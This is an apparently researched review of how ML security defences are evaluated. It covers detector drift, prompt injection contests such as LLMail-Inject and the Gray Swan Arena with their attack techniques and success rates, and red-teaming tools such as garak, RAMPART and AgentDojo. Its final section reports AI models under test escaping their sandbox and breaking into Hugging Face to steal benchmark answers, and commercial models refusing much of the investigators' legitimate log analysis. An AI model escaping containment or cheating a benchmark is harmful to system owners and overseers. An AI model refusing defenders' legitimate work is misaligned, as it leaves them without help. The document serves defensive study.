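VulDeePecker's reported precision was 86.9% on data in which 31% of samples had a flaw. On Chromium and Debian code, where about 9% of samples had one, its precision fell to 11%. The lower base rate explains less than half of this fall, because precision would have been roughly 60% if the detector's true and false positive rates had stayed the same.

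Chakraborty and colleagues found several problems that had inflated the vulnerability detectors' original scores, which explains part of their later drop in performance. After VulDeePecker and SySeVR had processed their original data, more than 60% of the samples were duplicates, so the detectors had often seen the test samples during training. The team also checked which parts of the code influenced the detectors and found that some relied on lines unrelated to the flaw.

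Synthetic data is therefore only part of the explanation, since Devign did badly on Chromium and Debian even though its developers had trained it on real code from FFmpeg and Qemu. Devign's code was not available, so Chakraborty and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description. Their version scored 57% on the FFmpeg and Qemu data, compared with the 73% its developers had reported, so some of the difference in the table may come from the rebuilding.

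The team then designed its own detector, ReVeal, to avoid these problems. It reached an F1 of 41% on the Chromium and Debian code, higher than the other detectors, but about seven in ten of its alarms were still false. Realistic data helped the researchers find the faults in earlier work, but training on it did not remove them all.

All of this code was public, so the researchers did not need a company's permission to discover that the published scores were misleading. They did not show how the detectors would perform on a company's private code, which Wan and colleagues expect to be even harder.

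Later tests on open-source code gave similar results. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) reports that the precision of four detectors fell by up to 95 percentage points when they examined the complete code of ten projects. *It Only Gets Worse* (2025) tested seven detectors and found that those built on models pre-trained on large amounts of other data held up better. Both studies tested specialised detectors, so their results do not show how well the coding agents of 2026 find flaws.

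### Training on the past and testing on the future

A company trains its detector on existing malware and then uses it against malware written later. Researchers often ignore this order when they test detectors. In cross-validation, a common method, they mix files from all dates, divide them into ten parts, and test on each part after training on the other nine. This is a form of data snooping, because the detector can learn from malware newer than the files in the test.

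Pendlebury and colleagues measured how well two Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, work on apps newer than their training data. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the team trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

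An unrealistic base rate can hide this fall. When the team repeated the experiment with 90% malware in both the training and test data, the scores on future apps rose to 0.94 and 0.96. A program that called every app malicious would score about 0.95 on such a test, because it would catch all the malware and 90% of its alarms would be right.

Pendlebury and colleagues also describe a subtler mistake. If the malicious apps in a dataset are older than the harmless ones, a detector may learn to tell old apps from new. For example, it might label an app harmless because it uses an Android function that was added after the malicious apps appeared. Researchers who combine two collections can make this mistake without noticing, because the test scores will look good.

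Yang and colleagues used BODMAS to test detectors trained on older datasets against each month's files from October 2019 to September 2020. They first set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless files in its original data.

| Detector | F1 on its original data | Best month | Worst month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained on EMBER | 98.6% | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| Decision trees trained on SOREL-20M | 98.8% | 98.9% | 95.7% |
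| Neural network trained on SOREL-20M | 98.0% | 97.3% | 82.9% |

All three detectors did worst in September 2020, the last month, but the decline was not steady. The detector trained on EMBER did better in June 2020 than in October 2019. The new files also came from a different company's database, so the results reflect a change of source as well as the passing of time.

False alarms were even less predictable. In February 2020 the decision trees trained on SOREL-20M wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless files, about 48 times the intended rate. In March the rate fell back to 0.13%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harmless software had changed. A company that tested the detector only in March would not have known that the rate could rise as high as it did in February.

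Drift can also be slow. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on the first 52 weeks of EMBER2024 and tested it on the last 12. It caught 94.5% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. But it did much worse on 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected when people first submitted them. On a score that averages precision over different detection levels, where 1 is perfect, it got 0.997 on the ordinary test and 0.57 on the evasive files.

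That comparison needs care because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of the evasive one, and precision falls with the base rate. The team also tested the same detector on malware from families missing from the training data. Malware made up less than 1% of that test, yet the detector scored 0.90. The low base rate therefore cannot be the main reason for the poor result on the evasive files, which really were harder to detect.

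Drift is an objection to relying on released data, since every dataset ages. Companies retrain their detectors to deal with drift, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that even retrained detectors may perform unevenly over time. Measuring these effects requires dated records, so a dataset with reliable dates remains useful for studying how detectors age, even after it has become too old for training a new one.

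Many researchers do not yet account for time when they evaluate detectors. Kampourakis and colleagues audited published evaluations of detectors for industrial control systems and found no reported test on a continuous stream of data, which is what a deployed detector receives.

### Labels and reliance on one dataset

Most malware labels come from antivirus products, so a detector trained on them partly learns to imitate those products. Joyce and colleagues caught some early labelling mistakes by waiting and scanning the files again. But if no product ever detects a malicious file, it stays in the dataset labelled harmless. If a better detector flagged that file, the result would count as a false alarm.

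Label errors also limit what researchers can measure. Suppose 0.1% of the files labelled harmless are really malware. A perfect detector would flag all of them and appear to have a false alarm rate of 0.1%. However large the dataset, researchers could not use it to show that a detector had reached the 0.009% needed in the earlier example.

Discarding files with doubtful labels makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier. Pendlebury and colleagues left out the roughly 13% of apps in their source collection that only a few antivirus products had flagged. A company can't leave out such files when its customers receive them.

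Wan and colleagues cite research in which up to 70% of the labels for code flaws in open-source datasets were wrong. They argue that companies have better labels because their code goes through several layers of review. This is one of the stronger arguments for sharing production data, although their evidence that company labels are better is mainly their own experience at Meta and other companies.

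A field can also adapt too closely to one dataset. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still tests its attacks against a detector trained on the 2018 version of EMBER. A familiar target makes results easier to compare, but an attack that beats an eight-year-old detector may not beat a current product.

The best way to check whether results carry over is to test on data from another source. Yang and colleagues made this easy by giving BODMAS the same feature format as EMBER and SOREL-20M, so a detector trained on one can run on the others without changes. They also found that a detector trained on a specialised collection, mostly malware whose makers had compressed or disguised it, had an F1 of 92% on that collection but fell to 47% on BODMAS in its worst month.

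### Privacy and help for attackers

Chat logs can contain personal information, which is rarely a problem with malware files. Zheng and colleagues say they made their best effort to remove conversations that contained it, but no filter catches everything. If 2% of a million conversations included identifying details and a filter caught 95% of those, a thousand would remain. Nobody can reliably withdraw a public dataset once people have copied it.

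Even with names removed, neighbours may recognise a user who mentions a job, a small town and a rare illness. The website's visitors had accepted terms that allowed the release, but the friends, patients or colleagues they wrote about had not.

A stricter filter can remove the evidence that researchers need. In an attack on an email assistant, the address where the attacker wants the messages sent is personal data if it belongs to a real person, but it is also one of the clearest signs of the attack. A company could preserve the pattern by replacing each real address with an invented one and using that replacement throughout. If even anonymised records are too risky, Wan and colleagues suggest giving researchers controlled access to a setting that imitates the company's processes and keeps the data isolated.

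Wan and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a company's dataset could also help criminals, who might exploit the flaws it reveals. They reply that defenders will use the same data to build better tools and will repair their code first. They have not shown this, and the outcome depends on how quickly each side acts.

The risk of a release depends on what it contains. SOREL-20M includes real malware, but the samples were at least 20 months old when the companies released them, and criminals already had them. The trained detectors released with EMBER and SOREL-20M may be more useful to attackers, because they can test malware against a copy as often as necessary without alerting anyone. How much that helps depends on how closely the copy resembles the product they want to evade.

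A company can reduce the danger of releasing data on flaws in its code by including only flaws it has already fixed. Chakraborty and colleagues built their dataset from Chromium and Debian flaws that had publicly available fixes. People who had not installed the fixes were still vulnerable, but attackers could learn little from the dataset that they could not already learn from the fixes.

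## Public attack competitions as a substitute for production data

A company can avoid many of these privacy problems by staging a contest. It builds a realistic copy of a system, fills it with invented records and offers prizes to people who can break it. Releasing the results exposes no customers, and participants know that the organisers may publish what they submit.

Contests also capture attacks that production logs tend to miss, such as phishing pages that fool a detector. Organisers know who the attackers are and can check automatically whether each attempt worked, so their records include attacks that no defence noticed. Whether these records can replace production data depends on how closely contestants' behaviour matches that of real criminals.

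### The 2021 phishing contest

Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a contest that ML security practitioners ran from 6 August to 17 September 2021. Contestants received the HTML code of ten phishing pages and had to modify it to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Each detector returned the probability that a page was phishing, and a value below 0.1 counted as an evasion. A perfect score was therefore 70, and the number of queries broke ties.

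Four teams scored 70.

| Place | Team | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two scientists from Kaspersky | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | Not identified | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | One person | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | Not identified | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Submitting one page for scoring used seven queries, so the winners' 320 queries would have covered fewer than five complete sets of ten pages. Researchers often measure the effort an attack requires by the number of queries it uses. The winning attack used 47% fewer queries than the third-placed one and 97% fewer than the fourth.

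The teams rank very differently by human effort. The fourth team probably automated its queries and did little work by hand. The third-placed contestant finished alone in 12 days, while the two winners relied on detailed knowledge of HTML and finished on the last day. If both winners worked on the contest on all 42 days, they spent 84 person-days, which is seven times the third-placed contestant's 12, not eight times as Apruzzese and colleagues state. Nobody recorded their hours, however, and if they started on day 31, when they made their first submission, they spent about 24 person-days, twice the third-placed contestant's total.

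The public leaderboard also affected the results. From day 12, everyone knew that winning would take fewer than 608 queries. The winners later wrote that they had considered building a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but decided against it because the leader had needed only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because the score of 343 appeared on day 41, and the winners submitted nine successful pages just seven hours later. They still conclude that the winners might have tried copying the detectors if the leaderboard had been hidden.

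A real phisher testing a page against the commercial detector in the company study would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether the company blocked it. The contest's detectors instead returned an exact probability. The contest also required pages to keep their appearance, which ruled out blurring or cropping a logo, two of the most common tricks in the company's logs. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the attacks that this company received.

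An earlier contest in the same series, in 2020, invited people to build malware detectors as well as attack them. Detectors had to catch at least 90% of malware, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. Attackers then altered 50 malicious programs without breaking them. The winning detector, which included a layer meant to catch attackers who kept querying it, stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers used a simple, well-known technique to get all 50 programs past every detector, so a company that looked only at the 77% would have underestimated what one capable team could do.

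### HackAPrompt

HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, applied the same idea to language models. Contestants typed text into a simple application, such as a translator, and tried to make the model print a set phrase instead of performing its task. The organisers compiled a list of 29 techniques from the contest and earlier research. Damianakis and Psounis point out that the list predates agents and has no category for social engineering, such as pretending to be someone's boss.

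In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) show how competition data can mislead a detector. They removed very short entries, such as "Hello!", and those from the hardest levels, then labelled everything else an attack. For harmless examples, they used sentences from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. They also replaced the contest's set phrase with random characters so that a classifier could not identify attacks just by looking for it.

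A classifier could still separate the two groups by telling commands from encyclopedia sentences. It might then block an ordinary customer who asks an application to translate or summarise something. The contest provided plenty of attacks but, unlike a company's own logs, no harmless requests from users of the same application.

### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a more realistic contest run by Microsoft and academic partners. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated user whose assistant could read the inbox and send messages. The user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of recent emails. An attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the contestant's email, the defences missed it, and the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. In one scenario, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

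Contestants could not see the assistant's reply, but they learned which steps of each attempt had succeeded. They also knew which defences they faced and how those defences worked. The main phase had 40 challenges, one for each combination of four inbox scenarios, five defence settings and two language models. Over both phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different prompts.

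The table shows results from the main phase. The success rates are for the profit forecast scenario with GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, while the numbers of attempts are averaged over all four scenarios and both models.

| Defence | How it works | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | A Microsoft classifier examines the text | 60% | 89 |
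| Spotlighting | Special formatting marks the emails as data | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | A program checks the model's internal activity for a change of task | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | A language model looks for injections | 32% | 506 |
| All of these | An attack must get past every defence | 17% | Not reported |

Fewer than 1% of all submissions succeeded, yet more than half of the teams got past Prompt Shield in this scenario. Both can be true because teams could keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.8% chance of success, a team that made 100 independent attempts would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate is rough because real teams learn from their failures, but it shows why a low success rate per attempt may not reassure a company.

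The contest also showed that messages that escaped detection were less likely to persuade the assistant. In the main phase, the assistant called the email tool for about 19% of detected messages but only 4% of undetected ones. Someone studying only the attacks a company caught would overestimate how well the missed ones worked.

The organisers strengthened the defences for a second phase by updating the classifiers, rewriting the judge's instructions and blocking messages that resembled earlier attacks. Nobody then got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers made these changes together, so they could not tell how much each one helped. Running a separate contest for every change would have been impractical.

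### How researchers used the email data

Abdelnabi and colleagues released the submissions, the contest software and the results of every defence. They could not release Prompt Shield because it is a commercial product, but they published its classification of every message. Outsiders could therefore check how well a production component had performed without getting a copy to attack. Several prizewinners, including staff at the security companies Trend Micro and SK Shieldus, became co-authors of the paper.

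The team also replayed the attacks on models that had not been in the contest. Meta SecAlign, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection, failed on 32% of the attacks, although its failure rate on earlier benchmarks was below 5%. GPT-5 failed on 22.8%. The attacks also worked outside email, succeeding 37% of the time against a simple coding agent that used GPT-4o.

Newer models resisted attacks better, at least when nobody had refined the attacks for them. The team had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of the contestants' techniques. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

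Other researchers have used the messages to test detectors. *CourtGuard* (2025) sampled 5,000 of them and described the collection as "real-world" attacks. People did write the messages to attack a working model, but the inbox was fictional and the participants were not trying to steal from anyone.

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, used the two phases to test how well detectors perform when the data changes. They trained classifiers to predict how far each message would get. When they mixed the phases at random, the F1 score for predicting whether a message would escape detection was 0.82. When they trained on the first phase and tested on the second, it fell to 0.46. The F1 score for predicting whether the assistant would call the email tool fell from 0.53 to 0.08.

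Some of this fall came from the choice of threshold, because the best threshold for the second phase would have given 0.65 instead of 0.46. The organisers had also changed the defences, so the same message could get past them in one phase but not the other. A company has to cope with changes in both attacks and defences.

Hashmi and colleagues also found that a detector could not learn from the contest data what harmless messages look like. They trained one on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and other documents. It wrongly flagged 65.2% of the prompts in NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Adding similar prompts to the training data cut this to 0.6%. The LLMail-Inject data contained only 203 harmless emails.

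### A contest with 13 models

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AI developers and government institutes, tested a wider variety of agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, the attacker had to get an agent sorting a user's email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

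The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack. Contestants saw the models under random names, so a model's reputation could not affect how often they chose it.

Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the team replayed 44 successful attacks on Opus against the other models, the attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Testing a stronger model with attacks collected on a weak one could therefore make the stronger model look safer than it is.

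Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack, because contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers would usually know less. However, the success rates also include failed experiments and beginners' attempts. When the team repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so a criminal with a tested attack could do much better than the average contestant.

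Success rates from different contests are also hard to compare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest with 22 models, 44 scenarios and nearly 2,000 participants. It reports an average success rate of 12.7%, four times the Arena's, but calculates the rate per user session instead of per attempt. The contest had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4% per attempt, which is almost the same as the Arena's rate.

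These contests produce attacks cheaply. The earlier one paid $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success, and the Arena paid $40,000, or less than $5 per success, not counting staff and computing costs. But the organisers kept most of the attacks private. Dziemian and colleagues published the test software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and the UK and US government institutes the full collection. Publishing everything would have given criminals working attacks on products in use. Contests protect customers' privacy, but outsiders may still have to ask for access to the data.

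### What merging the datasets revealed

Damianakis and Psounis found that public collections of prompt injections contain less variety than their size suggests. Their twenty source datasets held 868,374 records, of which 48.8% were exact copies of others. About 95% of the copies came from a research dataset, which shrank from 321,888 records to 4,190 after the copies were removed, and a 2024 contest in which people tried to extract a secret from a model. Near-copies remain because the team removed only exact copies.

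Contests and online games supplied 94% of the remaining records. Some of these records are not attacks, especially those from Mosscap, a version of the game Gandalf, in which players try to make a model reveal a password. Lakera, the security company that runs Gandalf, has not released its full logs of more than 40 million submissions.

The datasets also use incompatible labels. Some record only whether a text is an attack, while others record the attacker's goal or technique. Damianakis and Psounis therefore devised six categories based on how an attack tries to influence the model. An attack can belong to several categories. They had Claude Opus 5.5 label 4,663 attack templates from benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, and one author checked 300 of the labels by hand. They also classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents.

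| What the attacker does | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject | Disclosed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives or overrides an instruction | 99% | 99% | 13 of 13 |
| Imitates a trusted source's formatting | 35% | 76% | 5 of 13 |
| Disguises the text | 5% | 69% | 1 of 13 |
| Uses persuasion or false authority | 29% | 67% | 2 of 13 |
| Invents a role or situation | 14% | 4% | 2 of 13 |
| Dictates the form of the answer | 8% | 12% | 2 of 13 |

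Contestants who faced working defences disguised their messages far more often than benchmark authors did. Four commonly used agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six categories, and none includes an invented role or situation. A defence could do well on all four without being tested against some common types of attack.

The figures for LLMail-Inject are somewhat too high. Correcting for labelling errors lowers the share of messages with disguised text to about 63% and the share with persuasion to 59%. The sample also contains too many messages that made the assistant call its email tool. Neither problem is large enough to explain the difference from the benchmarks.

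By contrast, disguised text was less common in the incidents than in the contest, appearing in only one of the 13. The sample is small, and the accounts come mostly from security researchers who found the flaws, not from victims. Damianakis and Psounis note that the main trick often lay in how the text reached the assistant or how a page displayed it. LLMail-Inject could not reveal new tricks of that kind because every attack had to arrive as an email.

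### Testing the substitution

Contestants have different incentives from criminals. A contestant risks neither arrest nor the loss of a stolen account, and LLMail-Inject had no penalty for failed attempts. An attack that takes 500 tries may be worthwhile in a contest but not against a company that blocks the sender after ten. Gray Swan's earlier contest also paid for the number and speed of successes, which encourages people to reuse one trick with small changes. In the Arena, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios, and one person wrote all the attacks from that family that made it into the benchmark. Counting successes would make that person's method look far more popular than it was.

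The organisers also choose the target, so contestants have to keep attacking an email assistant even if it is difficult to fool. A criminal can instead send an ordinary phishing message to the employee who uses it. Contests can therefore show that an attack is possible, but not that a criminal would choose it.

Public attack competitions also cannot show how common attacks are, since the organisers invite the attackers and the contest rules affect the share of submissions that are attacks. Contests have drawn hundreds of thousands of submissions, but this does not contradict Uber's finding that prompt injection was rare among its employees' agents. A company that wants to estimate its false alarms still needs records of its own harmless traffic.

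*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) gives another reason to test detectors on a company's own traffic. It compared 15 prompt injection detectors on BIPIA and two simulated sets of agent tasks, with each detector set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, one of the agent task sets. At its normal setting, PIGuard also flagged a harmless message confirming a changed password. Liu did not use contest data, but if results carry over so poorly between artificial tests, a good score on contest attacks may not carry over to a real product either.

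False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that often flagged harmless text on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. Liu produced this harmless text by running the benchmarks' normal tasks without an attacker. A company could do the same with a copy of its own agent and combine that text with attacks from a contest, although the artificial tasks might leave out the unusual requests that real users make.

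Contest results are more convincing when they compare defences under the same conditions. In LLMail-Inject, the LLM judge detected 99.4% of the main-phase messages that made the assistant call the email tool, while two versions of Prompt Shield detected 60% and 68%. The messages were the same for all three, so differences in the contestants' skill or effort cannot explain the gap. The ranking could still change with a different kind of attack, and the judge costs more to run.

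Microsoft could test whether contest data can substitute for production data, because it ran LLMail-Inject and also sells Copilot, an assistant that reads email. It could train one detector on the contest's messages and another on attacks found in Copilot's records, then test both on later attacks from those records. The difference between the two scores would show how much the contest data had missed, and Microsoft could publish both scores without releasing any customer's email.

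## Open-source security tools as a route from research to practice

A company can learn from an attack in a paper or a contest only if its engineers can run it on their own product. Developers of open-source tools try to make this possible by releasing code that anyone may read, run and change.

The code that comes with a paper usually runs one attack on the models its authors tested. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *garak* that people who test language models professionally had to wait for researchers to publish code or write it themselves from the paper, and that much of the published code needed significant changes before it would run on another model.

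The maintainers of an open-source security tool keep its attacks working when the software around them changes. The tool's common interface lets an engineer connect a product once and then run all of its attacks. A company can also set these tests to run automatically whenever its software changes, as many companies already do for ordinary bugs.

### From CleverHans to RAMPART

The first libraries dealt with adversarial examples. Academic and industry researchers released CleverHans in 2016, partly so that people comparing defences would use the same version of each attack. IBM followed in 2018 with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which later expanded to cover poisoning and model stealing. In 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, which let security staff run attacks from existing libraries with simple typed commands, without knowing much about ML.

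Language models needed different tools because attacks on them are mostly written in ordinary language. garak, which NVIDIA now maintains, divides a test into a generator, a probe and a detector. The generator is anything that returns text, such as a model or a company's chatbot. The probe sends it prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and the detector checks the replies. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts, for example by paraphrasing or encoding them. Someone who discovers a new attack can write a single probe for it, which anyone who has connected a product to garak can then run.

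Microsoft's PyRIT, released in 2024, helps security specialists explore a finished system, including through long conversations with it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that PyRIT tests how a model behaves but does not itself run agents, call tools or check whether a system enforces its limits.

In May 2026 Microsoft's AI Red Team released RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT but is for engineers still developing an agent. The team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, had led the company's 2020 interviews about ML security.

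### A prompt injection as a repeatable test

To use RAMPART, a team first writes an adapter, a short program that passes requests to its agent and returns the responses. Microsoft's *Overview* of the tool lists what else the team must choose, including the harmless requests to send and the behaviour that counts as a failure. RAMPART supplies the rest. Microsoft's *XPIA*, the guide to its prompt injection test, describes these steps:

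1. **Inject.** RAMPART puts the attacker's text where the agent will read it, such as an inbox or a shared folder. The text might tell the agent to send all its data to an outside address.
2. **Wait.** The test pauses until the agent's search system has indexed the new item.
3. **Trigger.** RAMPART asks the agent to do something harmless, such as summarise some reports. The request never contains the attack.
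4. **Evaluate.** A check examines what the agent did, for example whether it called its email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient.
5. **Clean up.** RAMPART removes the planted text, even if the test crashed.
6. **Give a verdict.** The result is "unsafe" if the agent obeyed the attacker and "safe" if it did not. If RAMPART can see only the agent's written replies, it changes "safe" to "undetermined", because the agent may have used a tool out of sight.

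An agent may resist an attack once and obey it the next time, so a team can repeat the test and set a pass mark. The example in Microsoft's *CI Integration* uses ten runs, of which at least eight must be safe. If q is the chance that the agent obeys the attacker in any one run, its chance of passing is

P = (1 − q)¹⁰ + 10q(1 − q)⁹ + 45q²(1 − q)⁸

The three terms cover zero, one and two unsafe runs.

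| Chance of obeying the attacker in one run | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 5% |

An agent that obeys the attacker 30% of the time therefore has a good chance of passing the test once, but less than a 1% chance of passing five times in a row. Running the test after every change would soon expose the agent, provided that engineers investigate the first failure instead of repeating the test until it passes.

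The pass mark is also lenient. An agent that obeys 10% of the time will usually pass, but an attacker who sends it ten such emails has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* says that lessons from red-team exercises tend to stay in the reports on individual products. With RAMPART, an engineer can turn a finding into a test that repeats the attack whenever someone changes the model or gives the agent a new tool. The greatest benefit may be that this testing can continue after the people who found the flaw have moved on. But RAMPART tests only for attacks somebody has thought to include, and its documentation lists just one type, the prompt injection described here.

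### AgentDojo

AgentDojo began as a university benchmark, released in 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich and the start-up Invariant Labs. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in them, such as paying a bill. Its 629 security tests pair these tasks with attackers' goals and hide the attackers' instructions in the data the agent retrieves.

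After each test, a program inspects the simulated accounts and files to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both checks are necessary because an agent that refuses every request would be secure but useless. Researchers can add their own attacks and defences.

Meta soon used AgentDojo to test LlamaFirewall, and Uber used it to test ADR, which gave both companies a test that their own staff had not designed.

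In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, worked with its British counterpart to write new attacks for AgentDojo and test them on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. A company that relied on the original attacks would have thought the agent much safer than it was. The institute could concentrate on the attacks because a university had already built AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The institute then published its improvements for others to use.

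### How tools go out of date

Security tools age much as datasets do. One of garak's probes asks a model to write code and checks whether the code uses nonexistent software packages. This is a security problem because an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it for people to install.

The garak detector looks for invented package names by checking the names a model produces against a saved list of real packages. According to garak's documentation, this can cause errors in both directions. If the list is older than the model's training data, garak may report a real new package as invented. If the list is newer, it may include a package created after the model was trained, and garak will miss that the model made up the name. An attacker could have created that package, so updating the list can hide the most important cases. The documentation gives two dates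 for the default Python list, December 2021 in its introduction and October 2024 in the settings.

Other detectors look for set phrases. Garak checks for one famous jailbreak by searching the reply for words such as "successfully jailbroken". Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that this method finds only known problems, so they added classifiers that judge some kinds of reply by their content.

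A paper's code has the same weaknesses, and often nobody repairs them. A tool therefore has an advantage only if somebody keeps maintaining it. Derczynski and colleagues expected this to take a lot of work because vendors update their models constantly, sometimes from one day to the next.

### What download counts miss

The number of downloads is a poor measure of a tool's success, although it is the easiest to collect. A company that tests its software automatically may download the tool again each time it tests a change. A team that makes 40 changes on each of 250 working days would then add 10,000 downloads in a year. Another company may download the tool once and share that copy with a thousand engineers.

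Counting the projects that depend on a tool is somewhat better, because a developer must have chosen to include it. But public counts leave out companies' private code, and a project may include a tool without acting on its results.

There is better evidence that companies use some of these tools. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that Microsoft used RAMPART internally before releasing it. Microsoft also built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent of Foundry, its service for developing AI applications, so customers can run PyRIT's attacks inside a product they already use. The data scientists Mink and colleagues interviewed said they would look for a defence in such a product.

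Both examples come from the company that made the tools, and neither includes the number of flaws engineers found with them, nor does Microsoft's announcement of RAMPART. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because a large number could mean that the tool is effective or that the products have many flaws. It would be more informative to know how many of the flaws that outsiders later reported the tests had already caught, and how many they had checked for but missed.

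### Safetensors

Testing tools find weaknesses that someone must then fix. Safetensors, a file format for trained models, removed one weakness altogether.

For years, people who shared models often saved them with pickle, a standard Python module. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so loading a stranger's model could run any code the stranger had put in the file. Scanners can look for suspicious instructions, but attackers can disguise them.

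In 2022, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released Safetensors, a file format for storing models. Each file has a header that lists the name, size and position of every block of numbers in the model, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that loads the file copies these numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. Hugging Face and two partners paid the security company Trail of Bits to audit the format, and the auditors found no way to use it to run an attacker's code.

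Hugging Face also made the format the default in its main software library, so people who had never heard of the pickle problem saved their models safely without making any decision. This avoids most of the obstacles that practitioners described in interviews. A company can also adopt the format without working out how likely an attack is, because switching takes almost no staff time and barely reduces accuracy.

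Few problems in ML security are as simple to remove as executable code in model files, because a model doesn't need to contain a program. An email assistant, by contrast, has to read emails from strangers. Safetensors also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the model's weights, malicious code that comes alongside the model, or malicious datasets, which an intruder used to get into Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026.

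### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and tried to steal them.

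Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a timeline that Hugging Face published later. The agent used malicious datasets to make Hugging Face's software return the contents of local files, including secret keys. It also used them to run its own code, by hiding commands in a template that the software filled in automatically. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agent reached internal systems, but the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared connected with the benchmark or a similar one.

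Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack. Its staff first sent the logs to commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the team could analyze the logs without sending them, or the stolen keys in them, to another company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

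Supporters of open models claimed more about this episode than the evidence supports. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that Hugging Face could analyse the attack and fix the problem "only because of their access to open models". Hugging Face's own account says that the filters blocked the analysis of the logs, but not that they prevented the company from closing the flaws or removing the intruder. The company also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

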